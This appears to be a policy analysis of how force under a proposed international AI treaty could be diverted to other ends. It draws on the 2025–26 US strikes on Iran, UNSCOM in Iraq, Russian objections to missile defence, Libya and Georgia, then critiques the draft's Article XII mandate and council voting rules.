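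It also doesn't seem to have worked. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, Pezeshkian remained president, and The Wall Street Journal reports that the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful security force, is widely thought to have more influence than ever.

Critics deny that there was an emergency. DAWN (2026), a group that campaigns for democracy in the Middle East, argues that the strikes were not self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter because Iran had not attacked the United States or Israel. It also says that a weeks-long military build-up could not meet the traditional test for striking first, under which the danger must leave "no moment for deliberation". Oman, which was mediating the talks, had described them as a breakthrough the day before the attack. Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*, a collection of analyses of the war, includes a letter from more than 100 international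 law experts who say the strikes violated the Charter.

The facts about missiles are disputed too. Trump said that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States, but NDTV reports that American intelligence judged this to be years away. He declared the nuclear programme "obliterated" in June 2025, yet eight months later he was at war and his aides said that Iran had been weeks from a bomb. Both claims could be true only if Iran had recovered extremely fast. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. Iran might have been working elsewhere, but the aides' claim needs more evidence than the public has seen.

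The administration's main legal argument does not depend on there having been an emergency. In the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the department's legal adviser argues that the armed conflict with Iran had never ended. He argues that the June ceasefire was only a pause, so the United States did not have to show again that using force was necessary and proportionate, though he adds that it could have. He also argues that the conflict may have begun years before June 2025, with attacks by Iran and its allied militias, so his case does not depend entirely on the raid.

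The American justification for the 2026 war depends a good deal on the earlier raid. The American letter of March 2026 calls the war the latest stage of the conflict it had reported the previous June. On this view, a night of bombing "directed solely" at nuclear sites helped to justify a war on a navy, a missile industry and a government. If a strike on a data centre had the same legal effect, the country that carried it out could attack again months later for much larger ends without making a new case. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) criticises the letter.

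An enforcer interested only in stopping an Iranian bomb would have hit Natanz and probably some of the missiles. It might have needed to sink ships to protect its own fleet. It would have had less reason to ask for a say in choosing Iran's next leader, or to talk about tolls. Those aims look like diversion, at least in the sense that the nuclear danger made them easier to justify. The military build-up is less clear evidence of diversion, because the United States keeps forces in the Middle East for many reasons and has been hostile to Iran since 1979.

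### UN inspectors and American spies in Iraq

Enforcement also produces information, which governments can use for other ends without redeploying any forces. The best-documented case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts, equipment and an American spy plane from member states.

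Some of the security units that guarded Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, also hid weapons documents and equipment, so from 1996 UNSCOM listened to their communications. This was reasonable for an inspector, but anyone who learned how the units moved weapons files would also learn how they protected Saddam. In 1998 American intelligence took over much of the eavesdropping. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned that August, said that UNSCOM had lost control of it.

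In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to newspapers that American spies had worked under cover on UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq. In March the Washington Post reported that US intelligence had also hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the devices, which picked up Iraqi military communications.

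In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Their official aims were to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors and to reduce its ability to make forbidden weapons. Scher and colleagues include the operation among their precedents on that basis. Writing in The Washington Post a month later, the military analyst William Arkin counted 13 of the 100 listed targets as connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and 49 as connected with the regime itself, such as palaces, guard units and the secret police. He thought that planners had used information obtained through UNSCOM to help choose them.

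American officials could answer that the guard units were hiding the weapons. That is a fair defence of some of those targets, and it shows how easily information about who hides weapons becomes information about what keeps a government in power.

UNSCOM's inspectors left just before the bombing and never returned. Iraq had already stopped cooperating that autumn, so the spying was not the only cause, but it gave Iraq an excuse that other governments found hard to dismiss. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from states but refused to trade information for it. Iraq did not let his teams in until November 2002. During those four years without inspections, American intelligence agencies came to believe that Iraq was rearming. The United States invaded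 in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

Iranian officials make a similar charge against the IAEA. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they said were captured Israeli documents, and claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Officials also complained about the timing of Israel's attack, which came the morning after the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in early July.

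Grossi rejected the accusations. He said that the report behind the board's vote contained little new and could not have caused a war, and that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Scher and colleagues point out that the agency's agreements also require it to protect confidential information, and that staff can face criminal penalties for disclosing it.

There is no good public evidence that inspectors secretly helped the attackers, who had other sources. The United States revealed Fordow's existence in 2009, and Israeli agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

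Even an honest inspector can help a bomber by doing the job. The agency reports to its member states, including the United States, so if inspectors found the missing uranium and recorded where it was, American planners would know too. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November 2026 that the agency probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. He may have been making excuses, but any report on which underground halls survived would show how well the weapons had worked, whatever the inspectors intended.

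This problem would be worse under the draft AI treaty, because its technical body would give everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, without anyone having to leak it.

### What the case does to the precedent

Limited strikes can end without a war between the countries involved, as Israel's did when it destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In both cases the danger came from a single building that had not yet produced anything for a bomb. At Natanz and Fordow the danger came partly from uranium in metal canisters that people could move and partly from what engineers knew, so the bombing left the United States afraid of a stockpile it could no longer find. AP reports that seizing the uranium without Iran's permission would take a sizeable deployment of troops.

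A forbidden AI project would probably be closer to the Iranian case. An air strike can wreck a data centre, but its owners could have copied the trained model elsewhere in a few hours. A coalition that bombed the data centre would not know whether a copy survived, and would have good reason to strike again.

The Iranian case also shows that a frightened state may restrict inspections. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented them, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the site is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Inspectors got into the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that they have had no access to other facilities. That month the agency's board referred Iran to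 the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November, Grossi said the agency had been unable to track Iran's enriched uranium continuously for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

Iran may be hiding its uranium so that it can build a bomb. But it might hide the uranium even if it had no such plan, because revealing the location would invite an attack and give away its best leverage in negotiations. Before the bombing, a refusal to admit inspectors was fairly good evidence that a government was seeking a bomb. It is weaker evidence now, because a government that wasn't seeking one might also refuse if it expected an attack. Under an AI ban, a coalition would have the same trouble distinguishing a country that hid its AI chips out of fear from one that hid them to build superintelligence.

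Inspections can continue under the threat of force if admitting inspectors makes a country safer. From 2016 to 2018 Iran accepted the most intrusive checks in its history, and nobody bombed its nuclear sites. It now has less reason to expect that inspections will keep it safe. Pezeshkian told a regional summit on 4 December that those who say they favour dialogue "attacked us three times", but that Iran was still ready to talk, according to Republic World's *'We Can Finish Them Off Whenever We Want'*. Gharibabadi wants a permanent end to the war before inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the United States will be reluctant to promise one while nobody can say where the uranium is.

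## Russia: what other states fear, and what it does with force of its own

After two countries bombed Iran, it hid its uranium. Governments also guard against forces that have never attacked them, because they have to plan for what a force could do as well as what its owners promise. An enforcement force can therefore do harm even if nobody diverts it. Russia has feared an American force of this kind for two decades. It has also given its neighbours good reason to fear Russian forces.

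### A shield against Iran

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, to stop long-range missiles that Iran might one day build. President Obama cancelled the plan in September 2009 and chose a smaller interceptor, the Navy's SM-3, to be deployed on ships and at two land bases, Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland. The Pentagon calls the land bases Aegis Ashore, after the warship system they copy. Faster versions of the SM-3 would arrive in four phases as Iran's missiles improved.

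Russia objected to both plans. In 2010 it signed the New START treaty, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It then refused further nuclear talks unless the United States dealt with Russian concerns about the shield (RAND, 2015).

Russia has a great many warheads but still worries about a few dozen interceptors, and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, helps to explain why. The security dilemma is that steps which make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Jervis argues that the problem nearly disappears when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, since a state that buys only fortifications is showing that it does not plan to invade. Nuclear weapons reverse this reasoning. Each side is safe because the other expects retaliation, so a shield over one side's cities would make it less dangerous for that side to strike first.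 Russian planners can imagine an American attack that destroys most of their missiles, after which the interceptors shoot down the rest.

### Could the interceptors catch Russian missiles?

An SM-3 destroys a missile by colliding with it in space, so it has to reach some point on the missile's path before the missile has passed. This is hard to do from Poland against a Russian missile aimed at Washington, because the missile would fly north-west over the Arctic and the interceptor would have to chase it. An Iranian missile aimed at western Europe would fly roughly towards the interceptor.

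Whether an interceptor can reach a Russian missile depends heavily on its burnout velocity, the speed it has when its motor stops. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study with the Russian Academy of Sciences, considered a missile flying from Vypolzovo in western Russia to Washington. An interceptor in Poland would need more than 5.5 kilometres per second to reach it. Analysts usually assume 4.5 kilometres per second for the SM-3 IIA, the version meant for Poland. The interceptors that Bush proposed would have flown at 5.5 to 6.0, so they could in theory have reached Russian missiles. Russia therefore had a reasonable case in 2007, and Satellite Today (2007) reported that two American physicists, Theodore Postol and George Lewis, were making the same case.

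The fourth phase of Obama's plan would have brought back some of the problem, because its SM-3 IIB interceptor was to reach 5.5 kilometres per second. Sankaran, in *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia*, modelled what it could do from Poland. If launched at the same instant as its target, it could intercept missiles from five sites in western Russia, but not from at least nine others. Any delay over 45 seconds meant a miss in the model. Satellites need about 30 seconds to detect a missile rising above the clouds. Russian experts said that a radar in northern Norway could start tracking it after 140 seconds, and the defenders would need at least 15 more to calculate an interception and launch, for a total delay of at least 155 seconds.

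The Federation of American Scientists' *The Technical Basis for Russian Concern over NATO Missile Defense* (2011), however, argued that the faster SM-3s would have a theoretical ability to intercept Russian missiles. Sankaran's results are compatible with that if "theoretical" means the interceptor can launch without delay. Navy Recognition's *US SM-3 interceptors can take down ballistic missiles at initial flight stage* quotes a Russian general, Viktor Poznikhir, going further in 2016 and saying that Russian simulations had shown interceptions even in the initial phase of flight. This is hard to believe for the base in Poland, since a missile's powered flight lasts only about three minutes and the radar would miss most of it.

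Russia's fear is more plausible for interceptors on ships. Mostly Missile Defense's *Strategic Capabilities of SM-3 Block IIA Interceptors* (2016) points out that the reassuring studies covered only interceptors in and around Europe. Interceptors fired from ships near the American coast would meet incoming missiles instead of chasing them. In November 2020 an American destroyer near Hawaii used an SM-3 IIA to hit a test target built to resemble an intercontinental missile.

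Even so, each land base holds only about 24 interceptors, and Russia could overwhelm them by firing more missiles or adding decoys. The bases in Poland and Romania almost certainly do not weaken Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia's better argument was about what might follow, such as faster interceptors, better sensors and more ships.

### Could the launchers fire cruise missiles?

The other dispute is about the launcher. Aegis Ashore fires its interceptors from the Mk 41, a set of vertical tubes that American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets on land. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. The treaty allowed Tomahawks on ships, but the Arms Control Association reported in 2014 that Russia considered a Mk 41 on land a banned launcher whether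 or not it held any Tomahawks.

American officials replied that the tubes are only part of a weapon. In the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*, the Pentagon official Brian McKeon says that the land version lacks the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment for a land-attack missile, and that nobody had tested it with a Tomahawk. This is a good answer about what the bases can do now, but it is less reassuring about what they could do later, because technicians could install the software and equipment indoors without anyone outside noticing.

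The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Sixteen days later, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground-based Mk 41 launcher on an island off California. The Pentagon correctly said that this was a different system from Aegis Ashore, but the test showed that Mk 41 tubes on land could fire Tomahawks, as Russia had said.

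The same confusion now arises when the launcher is deployed. When American forces sent a version in a shipping container to the Danish island of Bornholm for training, the Pentagon took care to say that it held interceptors and no Tomahawks, according to the Kyiv Post.

### Why the offers failed

Russia wanted legally binding limits on the American missile shield. According to Sankaran, Russian experts had in mind changes to the radars' software, observers at the bases, and a promise to keep American ships away from the paths of Russian missiles. The Obama administration offered a political statement that the shield was not aimed at Russia. Ellen Tauscher, its envoy on missile defence, said in 2012 that the United States would not accept limits on the system's numbers or capabilities, or on where the ships could go, because the ships had many other jobs. The Senate had also made clear that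 it would accept no limits on missile defence.

The United States offered to let Russian experts measure the interceptor's speed with their own equipment. That would have shown how fast the existing model was, but Russia was at least as worried about later ones.

In March 2013 the Obama administration cancelled the SM-3 IIB, the interceptor Russia had complained about most. The Polish research institute PISM (2024) treats this as a concession to Russia. The United States gave up fairly little, since the interceptor was behind schedule and, as the European Leadership Network noted, government auditors doubted that it would work as planned. Russia kept demanding binding limits.

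Both sides later offered inspections, but at different times. In October 2020 President Putin proposed that Russia inspect the Aegis Ashore launchers while NATO checked that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory next to Poland, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. In January 2022 the United States said it was ready to discuss ways of confirming that the Aegis Ashore bases in Poland and Romania held no Tomahawks, if both countries agreed. In return it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choice, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*. By then Russian troops surrounded Ukraine on three sides and Russia was demanding that NATO stop expanding. Russia invaded on 24 February, and the United States broke off the talks.

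If Russia had been terrified of hidden Tomahawks, it would probably have tried harder to get inside the bases. FPRI's *Tomahawk and the Future of Stability and Deterrence in Europe* (2025) suggests that Russia may have been projecting when it accused the United States of the sort of cheating that Russia itself had done. But Russia's fear may have been partly sincere even if it was also useful to the government.

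The position in 2026 is worse for both sides. The base at Redzikowo opened in November 2024, and Russia calls it a priority target, according to Grosswald's *Redzikowo*. In August 2025 Russia ended its self-declared moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its part in the treaty's checks. American policy has also moved towards what Russia said it feared. An executive order of January 2025 called for defending the United States against missiles from any country, including its strongest rivals. The political statement that Russia turned down in 2012 would not have prevented this, because a later president could have dropped it.

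### Libya

Russia also has a grievance about a mandate it allowed to pass. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March 2011, as the army of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, approached the rebel city of Benghazi. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, imposed a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it. Brazil, Germany and India abstained, as did Russia and China, which could have vetoed it.

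French, British and American aircraft stopped the advance on Benghazi within days, but the bombing continued for seven months. In April Obama and the leaders of Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France dropped weapons to the rebels despite an arms embargo. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing the city of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

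An enforcer that cared only about civilians would have bombed the tanks outside Benghazi, and probably those besieging Misrata too. It might have concluded that no Libyan city would be safe while Gaddafi ruled. But it would have shown more interest in the African Union's ceasefire plan, which Gaddafi accepted in April and the rebels rejected because it left him in place. It would also have had little reason to hit a fleeing convoy. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that a limited mission to protect civilians had drifted into regime change. The mandate allowed the air campaign to begin, and Russia would have vetoed one that openly called for Gaddafi's removal. So the force was probably diverted in the later part of the campaign, though the governments involved could cite the phrase "all necessary measures" to justify what they did.

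On 4 October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning Syria's violent crackdown on protesters. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. The two countries vetoed another draft in February 2012, although it expressly did not authorise force.

That last fact suggests that Libya was an excuse. Russia had other reasons to protect Syria's government, which bought its weapons and hosted its only naval base in the Mediterranean. It had also joined China in vetoing resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the intervention in Libya. In 2017 it blocked the renewal of an investigation into who was using chemical weapons in Syria, though nobody could have turned the investigation into an air campaign without a further decision.

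On the other side, Robert Gates, the American defence secretary during the Libyan war, later said that the Russians felt they had been tricked. India, Brazil and South Africa all abstained on Syria in October 2011, though South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973. They had much less at stake in Syria than Russia, so their abstentions are better evidence that Libya had damaged trust. Several governments went on to propose stricter mandates. In September 2013 Russia voted for a resolution to remove Syria's chemical weapons that required a new vote before the Council could punish violations.

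Russia would probably have shielded its Syrian ally anyway, but Libya made its vetoes easier to defend, because Russia could present them as a matter of principle that other governments half shared. For anyone designing an AI treaty, this is nearly as bad as if Libya had caused the vetoes, because a state that wants to obstruct enforcement for selfish reasons will do it more easily if the enforcers have abused an earlier mandate.

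### Russian peacekeepers and Russian accusations

Russia itself did something similar in Georgia, with a weaker mandate and a larger army. After wars in the early 1990s, Georgia agreed to let Russian peacekeepers into two breakaway regions, South Ossetia and Abkhazia. In the spring of 2008 Russia sent more troops to Abkhazia under the peacekeeping agreement. It also sent soldiers to repair a railway there and called the repairs humanitarian work. In August it used the railway to move forces for its war with Georgia.

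Georgia started the large-scale fighting on the night of 7 August 2008 by shelling Tskhinvali, the South Ossetian capital, and Russian peacekeepers died in the battle. Russia called its response an operation to force Georgia to make peace. In 2009, an inquiry for the European Union led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini found that Georgia's attack was unjustified and that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers, but that Russia had gone far beyond that by pushing deep into Georgia. Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent in August 2008, and its troops remain in both regions.

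The peacekeeping mission added little to Russia's military strength, since most of the invading soldiers came directly from Russia through a mountain tunnel. But it gave Russia a legal argument, because Russia could say that Georgia had attacked its soldiers. A treaty that stationed a great power's auditors and guards in a weaker country would create a similar risk, since that power could say it was invading to rescue them.

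Russia's accusation about biological weapons in Ukraine would be very easy to adapt to AI. In March 2022, after the invasion began, Russia's defence ministry claimed that the United States was funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States did fund the laboratories, through a Pentagon programme that helps former Soviet states secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 11 March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. In November Russia asked the Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while three members voted against and ten abstained.

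The claim came after the invasion, so it can't have been the reason for the war. But it was hard to disprove completely, because a laboratory that studies a disease for public health uses much the same equipment as one that studies it for war, and the treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors. A data centre would be an even more convenient target for such an accusation, because nearly every country has some and nobody can tell from outside what the chips are computing.

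In Kazakhstan, by contrast, Russian troops left within weeks. In January 2022 protests over fuel prices turned into riots, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked for help from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states. It sent about 2,500 troops, most of them Russian, to guard airports and other important sites. Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, warned that once Russians are in your house, it can be very hard to get them to leave. The troops started leaving on 13 January and had gone by the 19th.

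The alliance's treaty covers outside aggression, and Tokayev justified his request for troops by blaming foreign-trained terrorists, though there was little evidence of them. The troops also helped keep an authoritarian government in power. But Russia withdrew without taking territory or installing a new ruler. It also gained little obedience. That June, Tokayev told Putin in public that Kazakhstan would not recognise the Russian-backed republics in eastern Ukraine.

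Several things probably helped get the troops out. The government that had invited them was still in charge and wanted them gone, and the force was too small to hold a country of 19 million people. China, Kazakhstan's other big neighbour, would have disliked an occupation. Russia was also about to invade Ukraine and needed its paratroopers there. Treaty designers could not count on the last of these, but a mandate could keep the force small and let the host government end its stay.

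### When inspectors see too much

Inspections are the usual way to ease suspicion between states, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments so often refuse them. An arms-control deal has to reveal enough about each side for the other to catch cheating, but not so much that the other would do better to use the information in an attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no deal, even when both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

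Their model gives the first condition roughly this form, leaving out the discount on future benefits:

S × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k

S is what both sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most a state can get for obeying the deal. In each period, a secret weapons project has a chance λ of succeeding, and inspectors have a chance τ of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the project. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if the project succeeds and becomes obvious or if inspectors detect it first.

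Suppose S is 10, λ is 0.1, k is 1 and the weapon's value, G, is 40. Then inspectors need at least a 22% chance of detecting cheating. If G is 80, they need at least 67%. Suppose also that inspections that catch more than half of all cheating would expose the country's air defences so badly that its rival would rather attack. Then the deal works if the weapon is worth 40 but fails if it is worth 80.

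Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. They write that Iraq had suspended its forbidden programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to his rule. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened if inspections had not posed this danger. That is probably too confident, given how many other reasons the Bush administration had for going to war.

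The INF Treaty shows how inspectors can check compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet officers in its most secret factories. The final treaty allowed much less. At one Soviet missile plant, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

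How hard this is depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of military technology on how easily observers can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and economies use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear material are hard to tell apart, but the material is kept in a few special buildings, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Warships are widespread but easy to recognise. Technologies that are both widespread and hard to classify, such as satellites, cyber weapons and biotechnology, fall in what the paper calls the "dead zone", where it found that almost every attempt at arms control had failed. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one.

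They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that governments restrict how states use such technologies rather than whether they own them. That might work for drones, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would be useless against superintelligence, because by the time anyone saw the forbidden behaviour it would be too late to punish it.

But their prediction concerns limits on military AI, where inspectors would have to separate military programs from civilian ones. A ban on large training runs applies to both, so nobody has to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have made tanks easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, but would have lost cars and lorries too. Under an AI ban, states would also give up something valuable, though much less than cars and lorries if people could keep using existing models.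 The ban would not remove the whole problem, because inspectors would still have to enter data centres that also serve armies and spies.

### Would Russia or China accept a rival's force?

China would be in a much better position than Russia, because it would share control of the draft AI treaty's council with the United States and help decide on any strike. China would mainly fear that the United States might act alone, using information from China's declarations.

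Russia would be declaring its chips to two stronger powers, and January's seizure of a Russian-flagged tanker has probably made it less trusting. Its AI industry is small, so it would give up less computing than either of them. But missiles able to destroy a data centre near Moscow could also hit command posts and radars, and Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on sites that its nuclear forces depend on. If the United States moved missiles closer to Russia and said they were only for rogue data centres, the argument over the Mk 41 launcher would start again with more at stake. Long-range bombers based in the United States would alarm Russia less, but they would take longer to arrive.

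Russia and China might accept sensors and short inspections at a handful of large data centres, modelled on the INF Treaty. Their position gets worse the more the ban depends on finding small clusters, because inspectors enforcing the draft's limit of 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites could need to enter almost any military building with a server room.

How much inspection is needed depends on what these governments think superintelligence would do. If they expect the first country to build it to rule the world, G in the inequality is enormous, and they would need near-perfect inspections of their rivals while having a strong incentive to evade inspections themselves. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests this expectation. If they expect superintelligence to kill its builders along with everyone else, G is negative and nobody gains by cheating, even without inspectors.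 Each government would still have to believe that the others had reached the same conclusion, which may be hard given that Russia and the United States could not agree about 24 interceptors in Poland.

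## Limits written into the mandate

The governments that bombed Libya could claim that the phrase "all necessary measures" covered what they did. An obvious remedy is to word mandates more carefully. Article XII of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, on Protective Actions, is a serious attempt to do this.

The draft treaty exists in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in the paper by Scher and colleagues. Article XII is almost the same in both, but the councils that would apply it are very different.

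### Before an attack

A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to. The treaty doesn't specify who judges the evidence, so the state that wants to attack can judge it alone, without first showing it to anyone. This makes it easier to bomb a suspect building than to inspect it, because under the paper's version the United States and China must both approve a short-notice inspection, while a member can order a bombing on its own.

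The reason is the need to act quickly. Scher and colleagues give a member accused of breaking the treaty 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, in the hope that others will wait for a ruling before they attack, but nothing obliges them to. A simple improvement would be to require the attacker to submit its evidence, sealed, to the technical body before attacking. This would hardly delay a sincere government and would prevent a dishonest one from putting its case together afterwards.

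The draft says force "should" be a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as a duty to exhaust the alternatives, but the draft only requires members to try other approaches first. A government could cancel some visas and begin bombing the next day. It could also call almost any race to superintelligence an emergency and skip the other measures.

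An attack must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity is the more useful test, because it rules out bombing a computing cluster when cutting its power would stop it. Proportionality rules out very little if the council weighs the attack against the danger, because nearly any war would do less harm than the death of everyone. Lawyers often ask instead how much force is needed to end a threat, and the drafters should write that test into the mandate.

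The list of targets is also loose. Members may destroy AI hardware and disable "specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development". Power stations and chip factories enable AI development fairly directly, and somebody might argue that a building full of researchers does too. Members must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so mission requirements take priority when the two conflict.

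### The purpose clause

A purpose clause is a sentence in a mandate that restricts the use of force to a stated purpose. Article XII contains an unusually blunt one, which limits Protective Actions strictly to preventing superintelligence and forbids using them as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims.

The word "pretext" weakens the clause because it covers only dishonest motives. Suppose a coalition sincerely believes that a government will rebuild its data centres for as long as it stays in power, as some American officials believed about Iran's government and its centrifuges. The coalition could overthrow that government and say openly that regime change was its means of stopping superintelligence. The clause might still prohibit this under "broader military objectives", but the coalition would have a respectable argument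 that it does not.

The next sentence in the draft, which bans permanent occupation and annexation, is better because anyone with a satellite picture can see whether an army is still there. Drafters who wanted to prevent regime change could likewise ban specific acts, such as attacking heads of government or taking any payment from the target's oil. Such rules would sometimes protect a leader who didn't deserve it, but outsiders could tell when somebody had broken them without guessing what a president was thinking.

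### Saying when it will stop

The attacker must publish a statement when the operation begins, or "as soon as security permits". The statement must explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, set the conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once they are met.

Article XII requires more than the United States offered for its June 2025 raid on Iran. But it does not require conditions to be checkable, so the vague one the United States set in 2026, that Iran's government "ceases being a threat", might satisfy it. A stricter rule would require a physical fact, such as a named cluster having no electricity.

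Three things oblige the attacker to stop:

- The coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended.
- Someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed the chips.
- The attacker itself decides that the threat has abated.

Allowing the attacker to declare that the danger has passed gives it something to bargain with, even though the declaration can only end the attack sooner. A government under bombardment might offer a good deal of oil, or military bases, in exchange for that declaration.

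Certification by the coalition should prevent that, because it lets others end the operation. But in the paper's version, the United States and China can each veto any decision of the technical body, so either could probably prolong its own campaign. The campaign also has no time limit, whereas emergency changes to the limits on AI training lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them.

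### The promise not to retaliate

Members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an attack meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. Read literally, these promises also bind a member that is itself under attack.

The promise is rightly meant to keep a coalition that destroys a real rogue cluster from being drawn into a world war over it, which also makes the coalition's threats more believable. But a later review decides whether an attack meets the requirements, and that review has no deadline. Until it is finished, a member that imposes sanctions on the attacker risks breaking the treaty itself. A government with a good enough pretext could therefore attack and be protected for months.

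In the model with invented numbers, a government with its forces already in place faced a total cost of 5 and took half of its opportunities for selfish attacks. Suppose the purpose clause and the public statement raise its cost of justification from 2 to 3, while the promise lowers its expected retaliation from 2 to 1. The total is still 5, so the article has no net effect. Without the promise, the total would be 6, and the government would take 40% of its opportunities.

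Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the use of force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They chose to include it partly because deterrence works better when everybody understands it, and partly because explicit terms can limit the use of force. MIRI adds that states which grasp the danger may attack anyway. These are good reasons for most of the article. A government that bombs a data centre under a general claim of self-defence has to report to the Security Council, but it doesn't have to list its targets or commit to a condition for stopping.

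This argument is weaker as a defence of the promise, which removes a risk that every attacker now runs. The drafters could keep the limits but apply the promise only after a review had upheld the attack. Honest enforcers would then run more risk and might hesitate over a strike that the world badly needed. That hesitation will worry anyone who thinks one missed cluster could kill everybody.

### Two versions of the council

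After an attack, the Executive Council reviews whether the attack complied with the article. Any member can also complain that another has misused a Protective Action. The two versions differ on who judges.

| | Website version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected for two years | The United States and China at first |
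| Most decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Short-notice inspections | Majority | Consensus |
| Report on each review | To a conference of all members | None required |
| Details of declared training runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |
| Amendments | Fail if any member objects | Council alone, by consensus |

In the website version, a finding of misuse against the United States would need eight votes if all fifteen council members voted. The United States would have allies on the council and would pressure the other members, but it could not block the finding alone.

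The force in the paper's version could almost certainly be diverted to other ends. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the council, but the draft never defines the word. If a finding of misuse is proactive, the accused member can block it by disagreeing. If it isn't, the draft supplies no voting rule, and even a majority vote would need both of the council's two members. No rule requires an accused member to step aside. MIRI describes the council both as acting by "unanimous consensus" and as a possible "neutral arbitrator", which are hard to combine when one of the two members is accused.

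The paper's council could therefore restrain a smaller member that bombed its neighbour and described the attack as AI enforcement, provided the United States and China agreed, but it could not restrain either of those two countries. Other members could complain at a conference held every three years and could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

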